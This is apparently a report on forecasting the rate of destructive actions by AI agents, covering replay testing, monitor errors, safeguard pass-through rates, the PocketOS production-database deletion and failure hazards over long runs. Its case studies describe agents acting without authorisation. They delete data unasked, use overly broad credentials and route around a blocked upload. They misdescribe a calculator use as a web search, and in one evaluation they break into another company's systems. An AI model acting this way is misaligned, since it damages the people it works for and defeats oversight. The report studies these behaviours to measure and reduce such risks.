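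The problem also occurs with real data. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the method underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all of them. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, but they used models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly artificial tasks. A company that uses a model as supplied cannot retrain it this way, so it should assume a higher chance than Jones and colleagues' 34% that the extrapolated rate is too low.

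Other researchers make rare failures more common, then adjust their estimates to correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. If the unsafe version produces a harmful output 1 time in 100, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those outputs, the original's rate is 1 in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into steps. If 1 in 10 prompts passes the first of four severity thresholds, and 1 in 10 of the prompts that pass each threshold also passes the next, then 1 in 10,000 passes all four.

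Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations, though they applied it only to excessively long and repetitive responses. They draw prompts from an artificial distribution and say the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. All these methods go further than red-teaming, which finds failures but does not measure their probability. Deliberately making an agent's failures more common is safe only where its destructive commands cannot affect anything real.

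### Replaying past work

The most direct way to match real conditions is to reuse real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Its researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove the last response and have the new model write its own. Other models then search the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and count the familiar ones. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the resulting rates with the forecast.

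OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 20 types of misbehaviour, its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a type's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also gave a prediction, replaying conversations predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

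Replay was not clearly more accurate than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 types, and for 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system.

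Replaying an agent is harder, because each tool call depends on files and services that have since changed, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. The imitating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that date, records of earlier tool calls, and read-only network services. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

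Replay also reduces the problem of models behaving better when they suspect a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests.

But a replay can reveal only behaviours that occur in its sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and notes that a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Even if the 120,000 agent runs had contained no destructive action, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1 in 40,000 runs. Replay therefore works best for estimating rates of common misbehaviour and for catching sharp increases in it before release. Estimating the rates of the rarest failures still requires a bound or an extrapolation.

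### Monitor errors at low rates

Bounds, extrapolations and replays all require judging which runs were destructive, and a model usually does this. In the earlier example of a model judge, false alarms outnumbered real events by ten to one, and the ratio worsens as events become rarer. Suppose that a company's agents complete 10 million runs, of which 100 are destructive. Its monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 1,000, so it raises about 10,090 alerts, of which about 10,000 are false. Treating every alert as an event would put the rate at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate.

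In principle, the company can correct for this. If s is the share of destructive runs that the monitor catches and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags, then:

true rate = (alert rate − f) / (s − f)

The correction fails at low rates because it requires knowing the false-alarm rate f almost exactly. If f were 1.01 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 more false alarms, as many as there are destructive runs. Having people investigate the alerts works better, and a large company could investigate 10,000 of them.

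Investigating alerts doesn't reveal the events a monitor missed. Suppose that another company's staff check every alert and confirm 20 destructive runs in 10 million, an apparent rate of 1 in 500,000. The monitor caught 80% of the destructive runs that testers had staged, which would imply 25 in all. But real accidents may look different from staged ones. If the monitor catches only 10% of real accidents, there were 200, and the rate is 1 in 50,000.

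Checking a random sample of unflagged runs would probably miss all of the other 180. A sample of 3,000 would have about a 5% chance of containing one, and finding none would give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, which allows for up to 10,000 missed events. The company should instead sample from the runs that could have caused damage. If all 180 were among the 100,000 runs that deleted or overwrote something on a live system, a sample of 3,000 from that group would contain about five, enough for a rough estimate.

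Few published tests measure a monitor's errors precisely enough. Yu and colleagues report that their model grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 items, though the question was subtler than whether a database has been deleted. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to allow agents' actions. The system wrongly allowed none of the 1,360 test inputs it should have stopped, which still leaves an upper limit of 0.28% on its rate of such errors. That limit does not apply to real use, because people wrote the test inputs and many are similar.

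Grader errors can also go unnoticed in OpenAI's replay results, because the researchers use the same graders before and after release. If a grader missed half of cases both times, the forecast would still look accurate. The median error of 1.5 times therefore measures how well replay predicts the rate the graders find after release, which may differ from the true rate.

### When the work changes

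A rate measured on past tasks is an average over those tasks, and the mix of tasks can change quickly. Suppose that 99% of an agent's runs involve drafting and research, with a destructive rate of 1 in 10 million, and 1% involve live databases, with a rate of 1 in 100,000. The overall rate is about 1 in 5 million. If database work grows to 20% of runs, the overall rate rises about tenfold, although the agent is no less reliable at either kind of work.

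The OpenAI study gives some evidence of how much this matters for chatbots. If the replay software had matched the live system perfectly, changes in what users asked would have put the estimates for GPT-5.4 off by a factor of at most about 2.5. This is modest, but Williams and colleagues caution against assuming the same when a model gains substantially new abilities or tools. Replaying WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave estimates that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. OpenAI warns that old public conversations may not trigger the failures that occur in current use.

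Rare failures are more sensitive to such changes than common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of tasks can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret. The squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the test prompts came only from the mildest type of attempt to extract the password, while deployment contained the other types.

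As with different kinds of agent, it is safer to estimate the rate separately for each kind of task, then weight the results by the expected future mix. This also shows which tasks have little evidence. A company with 10 million clean runs might have only 2,000 that touched payments, so its upper bound for payments is 1 in 670 runs. If its agents have never controlled industrial equipment, it has no runs from which to estimate that rate, and its clean runs on other tasks set no limit on it.

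## How a destructive action becomes damage

A destructive attempt takes effect only if no permission limit, automated check or human reviewer stops it. The pass-through rate, b, is the share of attempts that get through. In the few tests that measured it, b ranged from about 11% to 86%, depending on the safeguard, so forecasters can't assume that safeguards stop most attempts.

### What the agent tries and what its surroundings allow

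The rate at which an agent attempts destructive actions depends partly on its surroundings, as Bouke warns. During work at Anthropic, for example, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site because it could not upload the report to an internal drive. An automated check stopped the attempt.

Instructions can also change a while b stays fixed. In one comparison from *The Missing Boundary*, which Bouke re-analyses, agents had working tools for an out-of-scope action under both conditions, so b was one. They took such actions in 62% of runs with weakened limits on their authority, and in none when the researchers restored the original limits.

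Bouke also audited 22 publicly documented incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of them, the environment allowed the agent to affect things outside its scope. The other two were designed experiments whose effects could not leave the sandbox. Nineteen incidents involved open egress, where an environment intended to be isolated still had a route to the outside.

People usually write incident reports after something has gone wrong, so 20 out of 22 does not imply a pass-through rate of 91%. Even if safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, most reports would describe the one that got through. The reports that Bouke audited do not include the number of earlier attempts the environment blocked, so b cannot be estimated from them. Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, happened in ordinary deployment. The audit is more useful for deciding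 what to fix, starting with network access, than for estimating how often boundaries fail.

Tests could measure the missing pass-through rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but only 23 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke checked distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, and only 11 of those score the difference. Shasha Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested agents on simulated financial transactions, under rules that either blocked or permitted unsafe ones. One model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. That ratio of one half may only reflect how the experiment divided runs between the two rules. In a study by Ivanov that Bouke also cites, one model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, or 13% of the runs with an attempt. Both ratios count runs, so if the agents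 tried several times in a run, the pass-through rate per attempt was lower.

A safeguard that always works can hide a high attempt rate. Another study in Bouke's audit found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, but its software blocked every prohibited tool. Agents still tested the rules more often when they were set to reason for longer. A company that logs only completed damage would also see a clean record, and would not learn how often its agents attempt prohibited actions until the block failed.

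### Safeguards in real traffic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Claude classified each call from its context and judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

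The sample counts individual actions, as N does. Anthropic notes that this gives extra weight to agents that make many calls per task. That is a drawback for describing typical deployments but appropriate for forecasting accidents.

Claude's classifications are rough. In the cases Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 73% figure for human involvement is therefore an upper bound. Claude could also miss safeguards, because a customer may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see. All the calls come from one provider's customers between late 2025 and early 2026, nearly half are in software engineering, and some are simulations or security tests.

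The 0.8% includes ordinary acts such as sending an email to a customer, most of which the user presumably wanted, so it is not a rate of destructive actions either. Claude also could not see what backups the customer kept when it judged whether an action was reversible.

### Why the shares cannot simply be multiplied

The published totals are compatible with anywhere from zero to 0.8% of calls being irreversible, unsupervised and unprotected. In total, 20% of calls have no safeguard, 27% have no human involved and 0.8% are irreversible. Multiplying these figures gives 0.043%, or about one call in 2,300, but this assumes that the three traits are independent. Required human approval counts as a safeguard, so the 80% of calls with a safeguard and the 73% with a human involved overlap by definition. If every irreversible call had neither a safeguard nor a human involved, the share would be 0.8%,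 or one call in 125, which is about 18 times the product.

Supervision seems to be weaker where mistakes could matter more. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and that experienced users, who may bring more of the complex tasks, give agents more freedom.

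By itself, this difference calls for only a modest correction. If every destructive attempt happened on a highly complex task, 33% of attempts would have no human involved, instead of 27%. The error would be much larger if the companies that skip human approval also gave their agents the broadest permissions. Anthropic found few groups of similar actions that scored high on both risk and autonomy, but those scores are averages, and the analysis leaves out tasks that only a few customers perform.

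### How often a reviewer stops a dangerous command

A human reviewer may still approve a dangerous command. Anthropic's newer figures on this cover its coding agent, Claude Code, rather than the API. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and approved or rejected the agent's commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), which implies a pass-through rate of 86%. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

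If the people in the API sample caught dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, human involvement in 73% of calls would stop about 10% of attempts (0.73 × 0.136), and b would be about 90%. Treating human involvement as complete protection would put b at 27%, less than a third of that. The people in the API sample may be more or less careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects.

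The experiment also tested auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), a pass-through rate of 11%. Adding human review of every command would have helped little. Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, although they would have rejected about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate that 9.5% of commands would get past both, but 10.4% did. The error is small here because the testers rejected so few commands, but it would be larger if two strong safeguards tended to miss the same ones.

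These results come from Anthropic's test of its own product on plainly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not monitor file edits.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Users who choose auto mode may do different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of attempts, so neither is a pass-through rate.

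### The PocketOS deletion

Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it took nine seconds. Several things had to go wrong before the deletion could do lasting damage.

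The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when a login credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, without checking whether the volume also held live data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent later wrote that it had guessed, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. All of this contributes to *a*.

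To make the call, the agent looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, so the token's breadth raised b.

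Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, but the agent used the API. The agent's choice of route therefore determined which safeguards applied, which is the dependence Bouke describes.

Crane reports that Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too, and that his newest usable backup was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars for which the rental firms had no records. PocketOS began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The loss of the backups increased q, the chance of a large loss.

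**Recovery by the provider.** Railway also kept off-site disaster backups. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently in full. This reduced the damage from the loss of three months' records to a few days of disruption and emergency work. A forecaster who recorded the damage on the first day would have greatly overstated it.

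PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. On 13 April, another customer lost a volume and asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

### Which factor each fix changed

| What went wrong | Response | Factor affected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume without checking what it held | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic | a, with no known change |
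| The token gave access to the whole account | Railway said it would make token permissions clearer, but had not yet done so | b, once the change arrives |
| The API deleted the volume immediately | Railway added a 48-hour period in which customers can undo the deletion | q |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | Railway now delays the deletion of backups too | q |

Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, which would have lowered b. Railway instead chose a delay, announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). A forecaster could count the delay in either b or q, but not both. It fits better in q, because an agent can still take a database offline and someone still has to notice and restore the database.

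Suppose agents make 1,000 mistaken attempts to delete a volume, Railway accepts the token in 100 of them, and owners cannot recover the data in 20 of those cases. That would mean 100 outages and 20 permanent losses. A delay that let owners undo 95 of the 100 deletions would cut the permanent losses to about 1 but leave all 100 outages. If narrower tokens instead let through only 10 attempts, there would be 10 outages and 2 permanent losses. A company would gain more from the delay if it worried about losing records, but more from narrower tokens if it lost money every hour it was offline.

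The delay also applies only to volume deletion. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had run a command that erased data inside a database but left the volume in place. The customer asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received, and Railway replied that the two cases were very different because its safeguards covered volume deletion. A forecast should therefore lower q for volume deletions but not for commands run inside a database.

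## How risk adds up over longer tasks

The factors a, b and q(x) describe single actions, but agents take many actions in a run, and runs are getting longer. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 2,518 runs, which averaged 28 steps on one set of software-repair tasks and 33 on a set of command-line tasks. The longest run had 200 steps, and an agent that works on one job for days could take thousands. Whether longer runs make accidents more frequent depends on whether the hazard, h, stays the same from the first action to the last.

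### Adding up a constant hazard

If every action causes an incident with probability h, whatever came before it, the earlier calculation for a year's actions also works for the T actions of a single run:

probability of at least one incident in T actions = 1 − (1 − h)^T

The table applies this to an invented hazard of 1 in 10,000, which is high enough to make the pattern easy to see.

| Actions in the run (T) | Chance of at least one incident | Chance in a run twice as long | Increase |
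|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.99 times |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 1.90 times |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 1.37 times |

Doubling the length of a run at most doubles the probability of an incident. If a run of T actions has probability P of at least one incident, the probability that neither half of a 2T-action run has one is (1 − P)². The probability of at least one incident in the longer run is therefore 1 − (1 − P)², or 2P − P², which is less than 2P. The P² is the probability that both halves have an incident, which is counted twice in 2P.

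Under this formula, doubling the number of steps before a review almost exactly doubles the probability when T × h is small, and less than doubles it otherwise. For example, TinyFish describes an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and has about an even chance of an error by step 70. By step 35, the chance is already 30%. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula but claim that doubling the steps raises the probability "super-linearly at small h". For the probability to more than double, the hazard itself would have to rise during the run.

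If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a run exactly doubles its expected number of incidents, T × h, so run length doesn't affect how many incidents to expect from a given amount of work. At 1 in 10,000 per action, a million actions should cause 100 incidents, whether agents take them in 10,000 runs of 100 actions or 1,000 runs of 1,000. But someone who delegates the longer runs should expect an incident in 9.5% of them, compared with 1% of the shorter ones.

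### Time horizons

METR defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it predicts the agent will succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length here means the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both the 50% and 80% horizons. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them much faster than the expert would.

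*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results file gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, and a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, gives about 3.5 months for recent models. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

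Time horizons don't measure how often agents cause accidents. Most failed tasks harm nobody, and an agent can delete something important and still complete its task. The tasks used to measure time horizons also differ from long jobs in a company. METR (2026) notes that they are all self-contained and that none involves an extended exchange with a person, whereas most human tasks that last months need collaboration. The data still help forecasters because they show how failures build up as tasks get longer, and nobody has comparable data on destructive actions.

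### Whether failures come at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would take to do the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. One reason Ord gives to expect this is that a task may require getting past a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. His model is the formula above, with minutes of human work in place of actions.

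Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by fitting a Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model how long components last. It adds a second number, k, that lets the hazard change:

probability of success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's model, rises with task length if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and a k of about 0.37 for humans. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their values of k were no lower.

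In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant hazard rate was probably wrong. He puts k at about 0.6 for most agents. The table shows the difference this makes for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success if k = 1 (constant hazard) | Success if k = 0.6 (typical agent) | Success if k = 0.37 (humans) |
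|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The falling hazard means that agents are better at very long tasks than Ord first estimated, but worse at short ones. A model with o3's horizon of 110 minutes would complete tasks 99% of the time if they take a human up to about 96 seconds, assuming a constant hazard, or up to about 6 seconds if k is 0.6.

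METR uses a third curve, the logistic, fitted to the logarithm of task length. Hamilton found it fits about as well as the Weibull. Each fitted better for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. But the two diverge for very short and very long tasks. Ord calculates that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but says the data cannot settle the matter. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Accident forecasts concern far lower rates, where the choice of curve matters most and the data are least able to show which is right.

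A value of k below 1 doesn't prove that agents get safer as they work. METR's data compare short tasks with long ones and don't record how the risk changes within a run. Hamilton also points out that the longer tasks in the data tend to be harder. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another forum post, argues that tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

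Mixing tasks like this can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common and each has a constant hazard, with an agent's chance of success halving with every hour of task length on the first kind and every ten hours on the second. The average success rate falls by 28% between zero and one hour, but by only 10% between four and five hours, because hardly any tasks of the first kind still succeed at that length. Destructive actions could show the same pattern if a few kinds of work cause most of them, which is another reason to estimate rates separately for each kind.

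### Mistakes that go uncorrected

Other researchers think the hazard rises during a run. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, review 27 papers on how agents fail and describe a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which agents have limited ability to notice and undo an early error, so it spreads through the rest of the run. They conclude that the chance of an error-free run falls faster with length than it would under a constant hazard. They call the bottleneck a "candidate mechanism" and describe their review as a narrative synthesis, not a systematic one.

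Their conclusion doesn't follow from the bottleneck alone. Whether a run stays free of errors depends only on when the first error happens, which an agent's ability to recover can't change. Ord's original model already treats the first failure as final, so agents that could correct some errors would complete more long tasks than it predicts. Albayaydh and colleagues also cite METR's finding that agents succeeded on almost all tasks that take humans under about four minutes and fewer than 10% of those over about four hours. Those figures fit well with a constant hazard and a half-life of one hour, which gives success rates of 95% at four minutes and 6% at four hours.

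The review cites *LEAD* (2026) for the bottleneck, but that paper studied models solving puzzles such as Checkers Jumping, which differ greatly from work with tools and live systems. A study of web agents in the same review gives better evidence of a rising hazard. Agents completed 40% to 50% of tasks with a short history but fewer than 10% when the researchers placed the same tasks in a longer one. Because the tasks were the same, the longer history probably caused the drop. The agents mostly failed by losing track of the objective or getting stuck in loops.

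A long history can also make an agent forget what it must not do. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of more than 3,100 runs, finds that early planning errors carry through later actions and that agents get worse at retaining constraints as their context grows. When the history gets too long, many agent systems replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. Bouke reports that agents in *The Missing Boundary* took out-of-scope actions in 87% of runs when compaction dropped the limits on their authority. An instruction to leave the live database alone may therefore protect a run of 50 actions better than a run of 5,000.

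Uncorrected mistakes also matter for accidents because the first mistake is often harmless. An agent might wrongly conclude that it is working in a test environment and do no damage until it deletes something. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent makes such a mistake once per 1,000 actions on average, and that each action has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an incident after the mistake and no chance before it. A run of 100 actions then has a 3.5% chance of an incident and a run of 200 has a 10.5% chance, so doubling the length triples the risk. If the agent has a 5% chance of noticing its mistake at each action, the chances fall to about 1.4% and 3%, and doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the risk.

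Tests suggest that agents often fail to notice mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) places agents on desktops where an earlier agent has made an error. The new agent takes over up to 25 steps after the error, when its cause is no longer on screen. Agents recognised that something was wrong in at most 44% of the 2,250 situations, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, most agents eventually recovered when the software returned an explicit error, although one had 468 commands rejected before it got seven accepted. Agents did worse when nothing signalled a problem, which tends to be the case with destructive mistakes. A command that deletes the wrong database, for example, normally reports success.

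Recovery also seems to be a separate skill. In *Recovery-Bench*, which starts agents from the state left by failed runs, GPT-5 did much better than its weak results from a clean start would suggest. Tests that always start clean are therefore of little use for estimating the hazard after a mistake. Measuring that hazard requires finding the step where a run went wrong, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the best method in one test found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

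### Three ways for a run to end

So far, the calculations have taken the length of a run as given. In practice, an agent usually stops when it has finished, and one that cannot finish may keep going. Bouke's competing-hazards model accounts for this. It divides a run into successive tries, up to a budget of K. On each try, the agent may complete the task within its scope, with probability s. It may stop safely, by declaring the task impossible or asking a person, with probability g. Or it may escape its scope, with probability h, which is a × b as before. Otherwise, the run continues, including when something blocks an out-of-scope attempt. If the probabilities stay constant, then:

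probability of an escape within K tries = (h/r) × [1 − (1 − r)^K], where r = s + g + h

The part in brackets is the probability that the run ends in any of the three ways within K tries, and h/r is the share of endings that are escapes.

In the earlier example, an agent had ten tries, each with a 10% chance of completing the task and a 10% chance of escaping, and its probability of escaping was 0.446. If both chances are 1% instead, Bouke puts the probability at about 0.09. With unlimited tries, both agents would escape in half of their runs, but the agent with the 1% chances usually runs out of tries before it completes the task or escapes. Forecasting escapes within a limited number of tries therefore requires the chances per try, not just the ratio of completions to escapes.

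The model shows why impossible tasks are dangerous even if each try is no riskier than usual. For example, an agent might have h = 1 in 1,000 and a limit of 200 tries (these figures are also invented).

| Task | s | g | Chance of an escape | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be done | 5% | 0 | 2.0% | 20 |
| Cannot be done, and the agent never stops | 0 | 0 | 18.1% | 181 |
| Cannot be done, but the agent often stops | 0 | 5% | 2.0% | 20 |

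The agent escapes nine times as often on the impossible task because it makes nine times as many tries. In each row, the chance of an escape is h times the average number of tries, which is the expected count. A forecaster who counts tasks instead of actions will miss this extra exposure.

This affects how to read Bouke's figure of 47. It comes from OpenAI's report on a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents set up an unapproved message board and broke into another company's systems. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to the number of tasks of each kind, agents discussed the unsolved tasks (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47 times as often as the other tasks. This assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

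This ratio compares tasks, not actions. OpenAI did not publish the number of actions on each kind of task, so some of the difference could come from longer runs. With a budget of 1,000 tries, the invented agent above would escape 32 times as often on impossible tasks without any change in its hazard. Discussing a task on an unapproved board is also much less serious than causing damage. But OpenAI says that in other training runs, its models crossed boundaries when tasks were impossible because files they needed were missing. That suggests the hazard per action rises too, by an unknown amount.

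Bouke's audit of 22 incidents provides weaker support. In six, the agent could not have completed its task within its permitted scope, and in 13 it carried on instead of stopping. However, nine of the reports don't include enough information to tell whether the task was possible, and two readers who classified the incidents agreed on this point only 55% of the time.

Agents are also unreliable at stopping. One benchmark that Bouke cites removed a tool that each task needed, and nine models wrongly continued on between 23.5% and 73.9% of tasks. Software faults can also prevent an agent from stopping. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task and, when that failed, tried to give up seven more times. In that case, g was zero because someone had misconfigured the abort command.

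Operators can limit the risk by capping the number of tries. Suppose a company accepts a 2% chance of an escape per run. For the possible tasks in the table, the chance stays below 2% however many tries the agent gets. For the impossible tasks where the agent never stops, the company would have to cap runs at 20 tries. But the company usually can't tell in advance which tasks are impossible. Bouke adds that the limit holds only if the probabilities don't depend on the number of tries allowed, and an agent that knows it is running out of tries may behave differently.

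### What longer runs do to the expected count

When the hazard changes during a run, the expected number of incidents is the sum of the hazards of its actions. Suppose a company measures one incident per million actions in runs of 100 actions, then uses the same model for runs of 1,000. The next table compares a constant hazard with two alternatives. In the rising case, the hazard grows linearly, reaching twice its starting level by the 100th action and 11 times that level by the 1,000th. In the falling case, it follows Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6.

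| Hazard during a run | 1 million runs of 100 actions | Same total work: 100,000 runs of 1,000 | Same number of runs: 1 million runs of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 incidents | 100 incidents | 1,000 incidents |
| Rising | 100 incidents | 400 incidents | 4,000 incidents |
| Falling | 100 incidents | 40 incidents | 400 incidents |

If the hazard per action is constant, longer runs cause more incidents only if they increase the total number of actions. If the hazard rises during a run, longer runs cause more incidents even when the total stays the same, so a rate measured on short runs will be too low for long ones. Splitting long jobs into shorter runs would then help, provided each new run starts with a fresh copy of the instructions and without the previous run's mistakes. If the hazard falls during a run, splitting would make things worse, because every new run would start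 at the riskiest point.

A constant hazard is a reasonable starting assumption when the forecast runs are about as long as the measured ones. For much longer runs, the evidence on lost constraints and unnoticed mistakes suggests a rising hazard. Hamilton's falling curve describes failure to finish a task, which may have little to do with destructive actions, so it is a weak reason to lower a forecast. The fourfold increase in the table is invented, and no published study measures how the rate of destructive actions changes over a run.

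A company could measure this in its own logs by grouping actions into bands (1 to 100, 101 to 200 and so on) and dividing the destructive attempts in each band by the number of actions agents took in it. It should compare runs on the same kind of task, because hard and impossible tasks will make up more of the runs still going at action 1,000. At one attempt per 100,000 actions, getting ten attempts in each band would take about a million actions per band. The later bands would fill slowly because most runs end long before reaching them.

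## How many actions agents take and may take by 2030

Every accident forecast scales with N, the number of actions agents take in a year, but nobody publishes that number for the whole economy. AI companies do publish their revenue, how many people use their products, and how many tokens (word fragments) their models process, and a forecaster can roughly estimate N from each of these. All three estimates are about 1 trillion actions a year in the second half of 2026, but the true number could be ten times lower or higher.

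A company that wants to forecast its own accidents can skip these estimates and count the tool calls in its logs. Insurers, regulators and researchers need the estimates because their forecasts have to cover many companies.

### Estimating from tokens

The token route divides the tokens that agents use by the number each action takes:

N = tokens processed in a year × agents' share of them ÷ tokens per action

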